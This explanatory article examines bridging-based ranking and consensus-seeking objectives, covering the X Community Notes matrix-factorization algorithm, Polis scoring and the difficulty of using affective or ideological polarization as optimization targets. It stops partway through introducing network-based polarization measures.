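# How bridging and consensus-seeking objectives fail when they are optimized at scale

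## What are bridging and consensus-seeking objectives meant to do?

Bridging means selecting or promoting content because people on different sides of a divide approve of it, whereas a popularity rule counts approval from anyone. Social media companies use bridging to decide which fact-checking notes appear under posts, researchers have used it to reorder news feeds, and organisers of public consultations use it to find statements that opposing groups agree on. Bridging is one kind of consensus-seeking objective, meaning any target that rewards a system for agreement among people. Consultation tools were rewarding such agreement by 2013, and in the early 2020s people proposed changing how large platforms rank posts so that they reward it too.

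### Ranking by engagement

Most large platforms order their feeds by predicted engagement, meaning the clicks, replies, shares and viewing time that a post will probably draw from a particular user. Engagement is easy to measure and partly reflects what people like, but it also reflects what makes them angry. In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) tried to separate the two on Twitter in February 2023. For each of 806 users, they collected the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed, then asked the user about every tweet in random order.

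Compared with the chronological tweets, the algorithm's picks expressed more anger (by 0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility toward a political out-group (0.24), and they left readers feeling somewhat worse about that out-group (0.17). Users liked the algorithm's selection very slightly better overall but rated its political tweets less worth seeing than the chronological ones.

In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap after Twitter became X. They surveyed 715 American users about their basic values and compared each person's algorithmic feed with the feed of accounts that person followed. The algorithm was more likely to amplify posts that clashed with a user's values than posts that matched them. According to Engadget's *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately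 impacts Democrats*, Epstein's explanation is that the ranking gave replies far more weight than likes, and people reply to what offends them. X's former head of product, Nikita Bier, responded in August 2026 that the company had changed the reply weighting a month earlier. He also confirmed that angry replies had been causing people to see more of the same.

There is less evidence that such feeds have lasting effects on people. Milli and colleagues point to an experiment on Facebook and Instagram that switched users away from the ranking algorithm and found no significant effect on affective polarization, roughly how coldly people feel toward the other political side. A later experiment with nearly 5,000 X users, summarised in Nature Asia's *Social sciences* (2026), found that the algorithmic feed moved political opinions in a conservative direction, though a shift in opinion does not necessarily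 mean a wider divide. Because such experiments change the feed for some users while everyone else goes on posting as before, they cannot show whether ranking alters what people write.

### The proposal

The original case for bridging centres on that effect on production. Ovadya (2022), in *Bridging-Based Ranking*, argued that attention brings money, status and power, so a ranking system works as a reward structure for politicians, journalists and anyone else who needs an audience. Divisive content attracts attention, the ranking then gives it more, and careful work loses out.

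Ovadya, a technologist then at Harvard's Belfer Center, rejected two popular remedies because he thought neither gave content producers better incentives. A chronological feed rewards whoever posts most, and letting users pick their own ranking algorithm gives them more control but does little to change producers' incentives. He proposed instead to reward content that leads to positive interactions across diverse audiences, including on divisive topics. Given two articles about immigration, the feed would favour the one that helps opposing sides understand each other, even if the other would keep users scrolling for longer.

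Ovadya wanted a platform to find items that both sides already receive well, rather than show people more posts from the other side. He cited evidence that such exposure can increase polarization.

In *Bridging Systems*, Ovadya and Thorburn (2023) extended the idea from feeds to anything that directs attention, including software for mass consultation and human facilitators running a citizens' assembly. They defined the goal as more mutual understanding and trust across divides, which should make room for "productive conflict, deliberation, or cooperation". They state explicitly that they are not aiming for uniform opinion. On their account, a system might succeed by correcting people's exaggerated beliefs about what their opponents think, without changing anyone's own views.

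The simplest way to turn this goal into a calculation is diverse approval, which scores an item by how much each of several opposed groups approves of it. Ovadya and Thorburn illustrate it with a feed that puts the post both parties like at the top and the most divisive post at the bottom, though they warn that this picture oversimplifies. Ovadya had also conceded that heavy-handed bridging might stifle democratic argument or hamper necessary activism. He wanted representative panels of citizens to decide what a platform should reward, rather than companies or politicians alone.

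### Where agreement is now a target

Among large platforms, bridging has spread furthest in crowd fact-checking. On 25 January 2021, Twitter began a pilot called Birdwatch, in which users wrote short notes on misleading tweets and other users rated them. *Birdwatch* (Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues, 2022) describes an early rule under which a note needed 84% of its ratings to be "helpful". Outside researchers saw that a coordinated group could abuse such a threshold. Even without coordination, a large like-minded crowd may approve a misleading note because it fits their beliefs.

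Twitter announced the replacement algorithm on 3 March 2022. A note now needed helpful ratings from "enough people from different points of view", as quoted in *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri, 2026). The algorithm infers raters' viewpoints from their past ratings and credits a note for the approval that those viewpoints do not explain. Ovadya's paper, which listed Birdwatch among its early examples, came out two months later, so this deployment came slightly before the theory.

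Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022, Birdwatch became Community Notes, and users around the world began to see notes that December, according to *Beyond Community Notes* (2025). Since then, other platforms have mostly copied the approach. YouTube announced a pilot in June 2024 with a "bridging-based algorithm", as described in its *Testing new ways to offer viewers more context and information on videos*. Meta followed in January 2025. It started from X's published code and told users, in *Testing Begins for Community Notes on Facebook, Instagram and Threads* (2025), "This isn't majority rules." On 7 April 2025 Meta ended its third-party fact-checking programme in the United States and notes began to appear there. By September 2026 the United States was still the only country with a full launch, though Meta's *Community Notes* page lists tests in 16 Latin American countries. TikTok announced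 its version, Footnotes, in April 2025 and had qualified nearly 80,000 American contributors by the end of July.

Feed ranking has moved more slowly. Ovadya believed in 2022 that Facebook was already testing comment rankings that favoured positive reactions from a diverse audience. In the best documented feed trial, reported in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026), one ranker replaced political and social posts in real users' feeds with posts that a language model rated as valuable and engaging to both an average Republican and an average Democrat. A post's bridging score was the lower of its Republican and Democratic scores. These scores were the model's estimates of approval, and the research team did not systematically validate them.

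Agreement is also used as a target for written statements, a practice older than Birdwatch. Ovadya and Thorburn describe YourView, a non-profit consultation site that operated in Australia before the 2013 federal election. It gave participants more credibility when their comments won support from people who disagreed with them. Polis, an open-source consultation tool that Taiwan has used for digital policy, groups participants by how they vote on one another's statements and highlights statements with support across the groups. Language models can now select or write such statements. *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives*, a 2026 paper, used a model to select them, with prompts for a "consensus/bridging statement" described as "a reasonable middle ground". Ovadya and Thorburn's goal was wider than finding a middle ground. Two hostile groups may both accept a plain fact, or a sharply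 worded complaint against a third party, and neither is a midpoint between the groups' positions.

### Three posts and two groups

To see how diverse approval changes a ranking, suppose 100 people are split into group A, with 80 members, and group B, with 20. Three posts compete for the top of the feed.

| Post | Approval in A | Approval in B | Average approval | Product of group rates | Lower group rate |
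|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 90% | 10% | 74% | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Y | 60% | 60% | 60% | 0.36 | 0.60 |
| Z | 5% | 95% | 23% | about 0.05 | 0.05 |

Post X ranks first by total approval, with 74 people in favour, 72 from A and 2 from B. The last two columns give two common measures of diverse approval. Polis multiplies the groups' approval rates. *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (2026) takes the lower rate and reports that the two scores track each other closely. Y ranks first on both, far ahead of X. Neither score depends on group size, so B's 20 members count for as much as A's 80, and a majority can no longer push its partisan favourite to the top just by outnumbering the other group.

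Nineteen of B's 20 members like Z, but the product ranks it last, as average approval did. A personalised engagement feed would show Z first to members of B, because people like them enjoy it, while a feed that ranked only by the product would show it last to everyone. The product in effect gives each group a veto over the other's favourites, which is of little use to a group that needs to be heard.

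The score also doesn't reflect why A dislikes Z. The post would score 0.05 whether it was an insult aimed at A or an accurate report, which A's members find tedious or politically awkward, of a hazard in the one neighbourhood where B's members live. A platform can soften the effect by blending the bridging score with predicted engagement, but this restores some of X's advantage.

### Proxies and four suspected failures

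Approval across groups is a proxy, a measurable quantity that a system optimizes in place of what its designers want, such as understanding and trust for a feed, or accurate and useful context for a fact-checking system. Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once people make it a target. Many things can raise approval across groups, but only some of them serve the designers' goals, and hard optimization favours whichever is easiest to achieve.

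In an example that predates Ovadya's proposal, Facebook announced that it would favour "deeper" engagement, such as comments and reactions, to bring people closer together. Rathje, Van Bavel and van der Linden (2021) found in *Out-group animosity drives engagement on social media* that posts about the political out-group were particularly effective at generating comments and reactions, especially "angry" reactions.

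Bridging replaces one proxy with another, and the new proxy can still reward the wrong content. The easiest way to win approval from both sides may be to post about something nobody disputes, and Ovadya himself worried about content that is "bridge-building but frivolous". Early evidence does offer some support for bridging. Wojcik and colleagues found that notes chosen by the new algorithm informed readers better than comparison notes did, so the proxy tracked informativeness in 2021 and 2022. However, this was a limited American pilot, and contributors had had little time to adapt to the rule. *Needs More Ratings* (2026) points out that nobody has formally characterised what bridging-based ranking guarantees, so theory does not settle what happens later. Critics suspect four failures in particular, and each needs a different kind of evidence.

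*Community Notes* (2025), a paper on fact-checking across languages, raises the concern that bridging favours topics on which users can find consensus and may neglect claims that are checkable but contentious. A system that published no notes on contested subjects would offer nothing where people disagree most. A low publication rate is weak evidence of this problem, since many draft notes should not be published. Researchers can test the concern by comparing accurate, well-sourced notes on divisive subjects with equally good notes on other subjects. The concern is right if the notes on divisive subjects go unpublished much more often, and wrong if the gap closes after accounting for quality and the number of ratings.

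Homogenization, a loss of variety in what people say or how they judge, is harder to identify as a failure because some of it is intended. Ovadya's argument depends on producers adapting to the reward, so if contributors merely drop the insults, bridging is working. It would be failing if the substance narrowed because people abandoned arguments or rated as they expected others to rate, or because AI systems turned varied opinions into the same bland paragraph. Evidence of this failure would be convergence that begins when a system starts to reward agreement and does not appear in a comparison group. A calmer tone with as wide a range of positions as before would be evidence against it.

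Accounts can also manipulate measured agreement, either by feigning cross-party approval to promote an item or by withholding approval to block one. Meta presents the agreement requirement as a safeguard against organized campaigns, and it does stop a one-sided crowd from publishing a note alone. But *Needs More Ratings* cites work in which strategically placed accounts defeat the algorithm. Simulations like these show that an attack is possible, though a documented campaign that changed what readers saw would be much stronger evidence. It would be reassuring if attacks failed on the live system or required more accounts than attackers can maintain.

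Post Z is a case of minority suppression if it deserved an audience. To test for suppression, researchers need a standard of legitimacy other than approval, such as accuracy or importance to the people affected. Otherwise every unpopular opinion counts as suppressed. They also need a fair baseline. *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (2025) shows mathematically that an ordinary recommender can also bury the content a small group prefers, because the tastes of a small and unusual group are harder to learn. *Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation* (2026) adds that bridging-based selection typically lacks theoretical guarantees that would protect minorities. The suspicion that bridging suppresses minority views is correct if legitimate minority content reaches fewer people under bridging than under engagement ranking or a majority vote. Bridging could instead protect minorities,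 since a rule that ignores group size lets 20 people block what 80 would otherwise impose on them.

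## How does a bridging algorithm turn ratings into a score?

The three-post example assumed that someone knows who belongs to group A and group B, but X has no such list for its contributors. The Community Notes algorithm starts from a table of who rated which note, with "Helpful" entered as 1, "Somewhat Helpful" as 0.5 and "Not Helpful" as 0. From this table it infers where raters disagree and which notes get support despite the disagreement.

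Few notes are published, even though most ratings are favourable. *Gaming Consensus* (Selvam, Baxter and colleagues, 2026), a joint project of Stanford University and X, reports that 59.7% of the 126.9 million ratings in the public data of January 2025 were "Helpful". Only 7.9% of the 1.85 million notes had published status.

### The model

The core of the algorithm predicts each rating as a sum of four parts:

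predicted rating = global mean + rater intercept + note intercept + (rater factor × note factor)

The global mean is the general level of ratings across the system. The rater intercept measures how generous a person's ratings are, so a "Helpful" from someone who likes nearly everything counts for less than one from a harsh rater. Each rater and each note also has a viewpoint factor, a positive or negative number that gives its position on a single line. The product of the two factors raises the predicted rating when they have the same sign and lowers it when they have opposite signs. The note intercept is the helpfulness that the other terms don't explain, and it is the main score used to decide whether to publish the note.

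Suppose the global mean and the rater intercept are both 0.17, the averages that Selvam and colleagues use. For a partisan note with an intercept of 0.10 and a factor of 0.8, the model predicts a rating of 0.84 from a rater whose factor is +0.5 and 0.04 from a rater whose factor is −0.5. For a second note with an intercept of 0.45 and a factor of zero, it predicts 0.79 from both raters. If 95% of raters are at +0.5 and the rest are at −0.5, the partisan note has the higher average predicted rating, 0.80 against 0.79, but its intercept is less than a quarter of the second note's.

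This technique, matrix factorization, comes from recommender systems, where companies use it to predict which films a customer will like. A film service cares most about the product of the factors, because that part of the prediction depends on the match between customer and film. Community Notes estimates the same product but excludes it from a note's score.

The software chooses all these numbers together by penalised least squares, minimising the squared gaps between predicted and actual ratings plus a penalty on large values. Wojcik and colleagues set the penalty weights at 0.15 for intercepts and 0.03 for factors. *Needs More Ratings* gives the same weights for the current system, which X refits every hour for about 3 million notes and 1.5 million raters.

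The more alike two raters judge the same notes, the closer their factors end up. The main line of disagreement is typically political, although nothing in the procedure refers to politics. When Wojcik and colleagues tried a second factor, the error on ratings held back from the fit fell only from 0.076 to 0.073. *Two Fault Lines* (Andreou and Sirivianos, 2026) argues for a second factor, and reports that X's documentation still gives the risk of overfitting as the reason for using one. Selvam and colleagues worry that extra factors would pick up differences in taste, such as whether people like humour in a note. The algorithm might then reward a note for bridging a divide that hardly matters.

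The 2022 version fitted the model twice. The first fit gave notes provisional labels, and Twitter then dropped raters whose early ratings matched those labels less than 66% of the time, along with people whose own notes had scored badly. To stop raters from copying the labels, the comparison counted only ratings made before a label could have been public. The filters removed roughly half of all raters and ratings before the final fit, so the final score came from a selected group of raters. According to Andreou and Sirivianos, the current system also has a rater filter.

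### Why one-sided support counts for little

When the raters' factors and intercepts are held fixed, fitting the model for a single note amounts to drawing a straight line through a scatter of points, one per rating. Each point's horizontal position is the rater's factor, and its height is the rating minus the global mean and the rater's intercept. The slope of the line is the note's factor. The line's height where the rater's factor is zero, the neutral viewpoint, is the note's intercept, which has to reach 0.40 for the note to be published.

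If a very large number of raters at +0.5, all of average generosity, call a note "Helpful", each adjusted rating is 1 − 0.17 − 0.17 = 0.66. The points lie on top of one another, so many lines fit them perfectly. All of the note's support counts as broad appeal if the line is flat at 0.66, but as shared viewpoint if the line is steep and passes through the origin.

Different lines fit the ratings equally well, so the algorithm chooses the one with the smallest total penalty. Because the penalty on intercepts is five times as heavy as the penalty on slopes, that line has a slope of 0.73 and an intercept of only 0.29. The note stays below the threshold of 0.40 no matter how many more raters arrive at +0.5. With equal penalties, the intercept would have been 0.53 and the slope 0.26, and raters from one side could have pushed the note over the threshold on their own.

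Ratings from the other side remove the ambiguity. If people at −0.5 also say "Helpful", the line has to pass near 0.66 at both ends, so it is flat and the intercept approaches 0.66 as ratings accumulate. If they all say "Not Helpful", the line runs from 0.66 at +0.5 down to −0.34 at −0.5, and the intercept is 0.16. In this simple case, leaving the penalties aside, a note with unanimous support at +0.5 needs approval from about half (48%) of the raters at −0.5 to reach an intercept of 0.40.

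Once both sides have supplied plenty of ratings, their relative size hardly matters, because the line then passes close to each side's average. In this respect the model behaves like diverse approval, but it treats viewpoint as a matter of degree, so nobody has to decide where one group ends and the other begins. Support from people near the centre also raises the score more than support from people far out on one side, because when a rater's factor is close to zero, the product can account for little of their rating.

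Wojcik and colleagues chose the heavier intercept penalty because they had few ratings per note (a median of four) and thought that showing a bad note would do more damage than missing a good one.

### The tests for publication

To be rated "Helpful", a note needs an intercept of at least 0.40 and a factor between −0.5 and 0.5. The intercept threshold has not changed since 2022. The factor limit keeps out notes that lean heavily to one side even if their intercept is high. Wojcik and colleagues do not describe this limit, but it is in Andreou and Sirivianos's account of the system as it ran in 2026. In the 2022 version, notes with an intercept of −0.08 or below were rated "Not Helpful", and those between −0.08 and 0.40 stayed at "Needs More Ratings".

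X has added further requirements over the years. According to Selvam and colleagues, a note must have at least four "Helpful" ratings from raters on each side of zero, and sometimes more. The required intercept rises to 0.5 when many raters give the same criticism, such as missing or unreliable sources. X's *Update ranking-notes.md* (2025) describes a similar rule that raises the threshold when the label "Incorrect" is surprisingly common among raters whom the model predicts are unlikely to use it. This is one of the few rules that check directly for signs of inaccuracy, and it still relies on raters to supply them.

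Every note that passes the tests waits at least 30 minutes before it appears, while more ratings come in, according to documentation that X revised in March 2025. A separate statistical model can extend the wait to 180 minutes if it predicts that the note will lose its status again. The rules are slightly looser after publication, and in some cases a note that appeared with a score of 0.40 loses its status only if its score drops below 0.39. A note's status locks two weeks after the note is created.

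Andreou and Sirivianos refitted the core model on public data to see how well it accounts for X's decisions. In a randomly chosen pair of one published note and one "Not Helpful" note, the published note has the higher intercept 99.3% of the time. The factor alone does no better than chance. These two groups are the extremes, however, and the intercept separates published notes less sharply from all other notes (88.0%).

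X can also now publish notes that don't meet the published thresholds. It runs several scorers side by side, and since late 2025 these have included the Gaussian scorer, which can publish notes with fewer ratings after the core model has first evaluated them. In the reconstruction by *Needs More Ratings*, only 59.2% of the notes that X published between November 2025 and August 2026 met both the 0.40 and the 0.5 conditions. Some of the shortfall is reconstruction error, since only 77.8% of the notes that the core model itself published met both conditions in the reconstruction. The other scorers probably explain much of the rest.

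### A quality test that is also a volume test

The penalty on intercepts has a second effect, which the threshold of 0.40 hides. Call what remains of a rating after subtracting the global mean, the rater's intercept and the viewpoint product its residual. If a note has k ratings with an average residual r, the fit gives

note intercept = r × k / (k + 8.97)

An ordinary average would give the same result if the note had started with about nine extra ratings, each with a residual of zero. *Needs More Ratings* calls these ghost ratings. The figure of 8.97 is 0.15 times the average number of ratings per note, which was about 60, so it changes with that average.

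Rearranging the formula shows that a note with k ratings needs an average residual of at least 0.40 × (1 + 8.97/k) to reach an intercept of 0.40. That is about 0.76 with 10 ratings, 0.47 with 50 and 0.44 with 100.

If the viewpoint product is zero, a "Helpful" from a rater of average generosity leaves a residual of 0.66. A note would need fourteen such ratings, all "Helpful", to be published through the core model; ten would not be enough. Harsher raters would lower that number because their "Helpful" ratings leave larger residuals. In practice, the median note that X publishes has 57 ratings.

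The volume effect depends on how the software scales the penalty. Selvam and colleagues report that X multiplies the penalty by the average number of ratings per note across the dataset, so it is the same for a note with ten ratings as for one with a thousand. If X instead multiplied the penalty by each note's own number of ratings, every intercept would shrink by the same proportion and volume would not affect the test.

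Requiring many ratings guards against a few early ones that are favourable by luck, or that a small group of friends can easily supply. But the rule also holds back notes that may never get enough ratings. *Needs More Ratings* found 529,847 unpublished notes that met the reconstructed model's other criteria and failed only on the intercept. For 178,783 of them, about a third, the average residual was already above 0.40, so they would be published if they received enough further ratings of the same quality.

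Among the notes in this group that were at least 180 days old, 44.3% received no more ratings from established raters after the first day, and 68.8% received none after the third. This doesn't show that all of them deserved to appear, since a note's sharpest critics may not have seen it yet. But "Needs More Ratings" is literally accurate for a large share of these notes, and their status is not evidence that the two sides disagreed about them.

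### Ratings that move the score the wrong way

A favourable rating usually raises a note's score and an unfavourable one usually lowers it, but the model guarantees neither effect.

A note with 50 ratings whose residuals add up to 23.7 has an intercept of 23.7 divided by 58.97, or 0.402, just above the 0.40 threshold. An average rater, for whom the model would otherwise predict 0.34, then rates the note "Somewhat Helpful", which counts as 0.5 and leaves a residual of 0.16. Although this rating is mildly favourable, it lowers the intercept to 23.86 divided by 59.97, or 0.398, and the note falls short. Any rating with a residual below 0.40 lowers the score of a note at the threshold.

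*Needs More Ratings* points out that a "Helpful" rating from someone on the note's own side can also lower its score, because the algorithm then attributes more of the note's support to viewpoint. A contributor who mildly favours a note may therefore help it more by not rating it. This matters mostly for unpublished notes, since published ones can fall slightly below 0.40 without losing their status.

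In the reverse case, a "Not Helpful" rating raises the score. To keep the numbers simple, this example uses raw ratings and no penalties. Three raters at −0.6, −0.5 and −0.4 all give a note 1, so the best line through the points is flat, and its height at zero, which is the score, is 1. Then a rater at −1 gives the note 0. The new point pulls the left end of the line down, so the line slopes steeply upward to the right and its height at zero rises to about 1.88.

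Selvam and colleagues derive the general condition under which a "Not Helpful" rating leaves the intercept higher than a "Helpful" one would. The existing raters must be tightly clustered on one side, and the new rater must be further out on that same side. This makes some sense, because a critic from the supporters' own side makes their support look less partisan. But Selvam and colleagues call the property "arguably undesirable", and it is hard to see why a rater who clicks "Not Helpful" would want this result.

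The penalties considerably reduce this effect. With 8.97 ghost ratings on the intercept and a fifth of that weight on the factor, the intercept in the three-rater example falls from 0.19 to 0.17, as it should. But with thirty raters spread evenly over the same three positions, the critic at −1 raises the intercept from 0.41 to 0.46. X would still not publish that note, because its factor is about −0.73 and it has no support from the positive side. The other publication requirements catch the most obvious cases, but smaller distortions of the same kind can occur in notes with more mixed support.

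### Did it beat a simple vote?

The main direct comparison of ranking methods dates from December 2021, before the algorithm went live. Wojcik and colleagues surveyed 7,387 Twitter users who were not Birdwatch contributors, using 38 notes that had scored well under at least one of eight candidate methods. Some people saw only a misleading tweet, and others saw the tweet with a note. Notes that passed the old 84% rule made people 22% less likely to agree with the tweet's main claim, which was no better than the average for all the notes tested. Notes chosen by matrix factorization made them 41% less likely to agree.

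Readers were also more likely to find those notes helpful than the baselines, by about three percentage points among Democrats and ten among Republicans. Bridging should produce this pattern, since the larger gain was among Republicans, who had been less satisfied.

The size of the advantage is less certain than its direction. Twitter used this survey to choose among the candidate algorithms, and the algorithm that scores best in such a comparison tends to look better than it is. In a second survey of 15,935 users in April 2022, notes picked by the chosen algorithm reduced agreement by about 26%, with no significant difference between the parties. That survey did not include notes chosen by the old rule, so it cannot show how much of the advantage remained.

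The result also depends on what people are asked. Wojcik and colleagues found no significant effect when they asked whether the tweet was "accurate" rather than whether people agreed with its claim. They suspect that some readers accept a correction but still feel that the tweet expresses a larger truth.

Twitter's live experiment found that people who saw notes were 25–34% less likely to like or retweet the posts the notes appeared under. Because it compared showing notes with showing none, it supports showing notes but provides little evidence about how to choose them. The case for bridging over a supermajority vote therefore rests mainly on one survey of 38 notes, run by the company that built the system.

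### Other ways to score agreement

Polis also begins with a table of votes and applies a form of matrix factorization, but unlike Community Notes it then divides participants into groups. Its product of approval rates, known as group-informed consensus, includes a small correction:

score = product over all groups of (agree votes in the group + 1) / (all votes in the group + 2)

The added 1 and 2 keep a group with very few votes from producing an extreme rate. A group in which both of two voters agree counts as 75% in favour, and a group that has not voted counts as 50%. The additions act as two evenly split ghost votes, whereas the nine in Community Notes all pull toward zero. Post Y in the earlier example, with 60% approval in both the group of 80 and the group of 20, scores 0.35 under this formula instead of 0.36.

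Polis uses participants' actual votes, and its score is easier to explain to them than a note intercept, but it relies on the assumption that the groups are real. Two people with nearly identical votes may be placed in different groups, and their agreement then counts as agreement across groups. The score also depends on the number of groups. A statement with 70% approval in every group scores about 0.49 with two groups and 0.24 with four, so scores aren't comparable between consultations with different numbers of groups.

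Both methods have to wait for people to vote, but a platform can use a text classifier to score posts as soon as they appear, including those that would never attract enough votes for Polis or Community Notes. Developers train such a classifier on examples that people have labelled. Jigsaw, a technology unit of Google, has built classifiers that estimate how likely a reader is to see qualities such as curiosity or compassion in a comment.

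The classifier scores a post only on its wording. Using it for bridging assumes that the labellers' judgement carries over to other communities and that compassionate or curious language leads opposing sides to understand each other. Either assumption can be wrong for a particular post. For example, a false rumour can express compassion for its supposed victims, and a blunt correction may be what both sides need.

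A note's wording carries some information about how raters will respond. Selvam and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict a note's intercept and factor from its text, and the errors clustered around zero. But the network had no access to the post the note was meant to correct or the sources it cited, so it could not check whether the note was true.

A language model can estimate approval more directly, as in the feed trial that scored posts for approval by an average Republican and an average Democrat. A developer could also have a model predict the ratings of many individual contributors and feed those predictions into the Community Notes formula. Like a classifier, either system can score a post that nobody has rated yet, and it at least predicts both sides' reactions instead of inferring them from tone.

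However, it uses no actual reactions from people. The designer has to name the sides in advance and may miss a divide, whereas Polis and Community Notes identify divisions from the votes. The model must also predict accurately what each side would approve of, and an "average Republican" built from public text may resemble a stereotype more than it resembles the Republicans on a particular platform. Developers can test this by comparing predicted with actual approval on posts that members of both parties have rated. Without such a test, prediction errors can persist indefinitely because there are no incoming votes to correct them.

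## How do affective and ideological polarization differ, and can either serve as a target?

A bridging score describes how people react to a particular note or post, but most advocates of bridging hope for a less polarized society. A platform could in principle adjust its ranking to improve a depolarization metric, a number used to measure or reward a reduction in polarization. Political scientists distinguish polarization in people's feelings from polarization in their opinions, and one can rise while the other stays the same.

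### Feelings toward the other side

Affective polarization is the gap between how warmly people feel toward their own political side and toward the other. Iyengar, Sood and Lelkes (2012) argued in *Affect, Not Ideology* that this gap was a better sign of a divided public than disagreement over policy. Researchers had spent years disputing whether ordinary Americans' policy views were moving apart, but few had looked at whether Democrats and Republicans disliked each other.

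Researchers usually measure affective polarization with the feeling thermometer, a survey question in which people rate a group from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). The thermometer gap is a person's rating of their own party minus their rating of the other party. Iyengar and colleagues tracked both ratings in the American National Election Studies, a long series of national surveys. Partisans' ratings of their own party stayed near 70 for three decades, while their ratings of the other party fell by about 15 points after 1988, to just above 30 in 2008. The gap therefore widened because partisans came to dislike the other party more. For comparison, Democrats gave big business an average of 51, and Republicans gave people on welfare 50.

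Social-distance questions measure how close people would let a member of the other side come. In 1960, 5% of Republicans and 4% of Democrats said they would be displeased if a son or daughter married a supporter of the other party. In 2008, 27% of Republicans and 20% of Democrats said they would be upset, and in 2010, 49% and 33% said they would be unhappy. Some of the increase between 2008 and 2010 probably comes from the different answer options, which ran from "not at all upset" to "very upset" in 2008 and from very happy to very unhappy in 2010. Interviewers also asked the 1960 question in person, while the later surveys were online, and Iyengar and colleagues concede that the true rise may be somewhat smaller than it looks.

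Wording affects the thermometer too. In 1980 and 1982 the election surveys asked people to rate both "Democrats" and "Republicans" and the two parties by name. In 1980 the average gap was 19 points for the parties' supporters and 25 for the parties themselves. Druckman and Levendusky (2019) offered an explanation in *What Do We Measure When We Measure Affective Polarization?* People asked about the other party tend to think of its politicians, whom they like less than its ordinary voters. They also found that the social-distance questions behave differently from the other items, so the measures are not freely interchangeable. In *(Mis)estimating Affective Polarization* (Druckman, Klar and colleagues, 2022), vague questions exaggerated respondents' hostility by leading them to rely on inaccurate stereotypes of the other party.

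A randomized experiment in which everyone answers the same question is still valid, because the wording affects both groups alike, but the wording does affect what the result means. A feed that narrows the thermometer gap may have changed how people feel about senators without changing how they feel about their neighbours.

### Distance between opinions

Ideological polarization is the distance between groups' positions on issues, or how consistently those positions line up by group. Researchers measure it in at least three ways: by comparing the two parties' average positions, by measuring how widely opinions are spread across the whole population, or by checking how well a person's party predicts their views (called sorting).

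The distance between parties can grow while the spread of opinion stays the same, even in a population of four voters. Suppose two voters hold position −1 on a tax question and two hold +1. If each of two parties has one voter of each kind, both parties average 0 and the distance between them is 0. If the +1 voter in one party and the −1 voter in the other then switch parties, the averages become −1 and +1, the distance is 2, and party predicts opinion perfectly. The spread of opinion is unchanged because nobody has changed their mind about the tax.

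Much of the American debate over polarization was about this difference. In Iyengar and colleagues' account, one camp pointed out that the average distance between the ideological positions of non-activist Democrats and Republicans nearly doubled between 1972 and 2004. The other camp replied that most Americans were still centrists and that voters had mainly sorted themselves into the party that suited them. Both can be true of the same electorate. So if a platform sees the distance between parties fall, people may have moderated their views or changed their party label, and only the first has to do with persuasion.

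### How far the two move together

If dislike of the other party came mostly from policy disagreement, a platform could measure either one and expect the other to follow. Iyengar and colleagues tested that premise with election surveys from 1988 and 2004. They predicted each partisan's thermometer gap from views on economic and cultural issues, strength of party identification, interest in politics and demographic background.

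Economic views mattered somewhat. With every variable rescaled to run from 0 to 1, moving from the least to the most partisan economic position was associated with an increase of 0.12 to 0.20 in the gap. The difference between weak and strong party identifiers was as large or larger, from 0.17 to 0.26. Views on abortion, gay rights and gender equality had no detectable relationship with the gap, which is surprising given how contentious those subjects are. Liberal Democrats and conservative Republicans, whose views match their party's, had only modestly larger gaps than other partisans.

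These figures may understate the link. Strength of party identification probably reflects a person's policy views as well as their loyalty, so a model that holds it constant removes part of the effect of policy. Iyengar and colleagues report in a footnote that the estimated effects of policy views are larger when they leave it out. Among Republicans, the link with economic views also became stronger between 1988 and 2004. Still, dislike can change without any change in policy views. The same respondents' feelings grew more polarized during the 2008 presidential campaign, and the increase was about twice as large in battleground states, where the campaigning was most intense.

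Mason (2015) describes the result as an electorate that "may agree on many things, but nonetheless cannot get along". Conversely, friends and relatives often disagree sharply about taxes without disliking each other. A platform therefore cannot take a fall in one kind of polarization as evidence of a fall in the other.

Most of this evidence is American, and the United States is unusual. *Affective and interactional polarization align across countries* (Falkenberg, Zollo and colleagues, 2023) cites a comparison of 12 wealthy democracies over four decades in which the United States had the largest increase in affective polarization and six countries had a decrease. A metric that suits the American two-party system may not suit countries with five or six parties, where people dislike several opposing groups to different degrees.

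### A better number for the wrong reason

Suppose a platform rewards its ranking system for narrowing the thermometer gap among its users. These users initially rate their own side 80 and the other side 20. Any of the following changes would cut the gap from 60 to 55.

| Change | Own side | Other side | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting point) | 80 | 20 | 60 |
| Users warm toward the other side | 80 | 25 | 55 |
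| Users cool toward their own side | 75 | 20 | 55 |
| Users cool toward both sides | 70 | 15 | 55 |

Only the first of these changes is what most people mean by depolarization. In the last row, users dislike their opponents more than they did at the start, yet the metric still shows the same five-point improvement. A feed full of stories about corruption in both parties might well produce this result.

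The average gap can also fall without anyone feeling differently. Suppose half of 100 users have a gap of 80 and half have a gap of 40, for an average of 60. If 20 of the more hostile users leave, the average among the remaining 80 is 55. Because a platform normally surveys people who still use it, this drop would look like success unless the platform also surveyed those who left.

In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, a six-month experiment on three platforms, the gap between participants' feelings toward their own party and the other narrowed partly because they felt less warmly about their own. Some people would welcome that because they think less loyal voters hold their own politicians to account. But weakening party loyalty is a different aim from improving feelings toward opponents, and a platform that pursues it ought to say so.

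Reporting the two ratings separately is an easy precaution that lets readers see which one moved. The Polarization Research Lab's *Election 2024 Report* does this for the weeks after the American presidential election, when Democrats rated fellow Democrats at 75.9 and Republicans rated Democrats at 30.3. But separate reporting doesn't help a ranking system whose reward is the single combined number. A designer could reward only warmth toward the other side, but the system could easily earn that reward by showing people flattering and unrepresentative members of the other party.

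### Polarization as a property of a network

Surveys are slow and expensive, so a platform that wanted to optimize polarization from day to day would probably use data it already holds, such as who interacts with whom and what opinions they express. Computer scientists study such measures with the Friedkin-Johnsen model, a mathematical account of how opinions spread through a social network.

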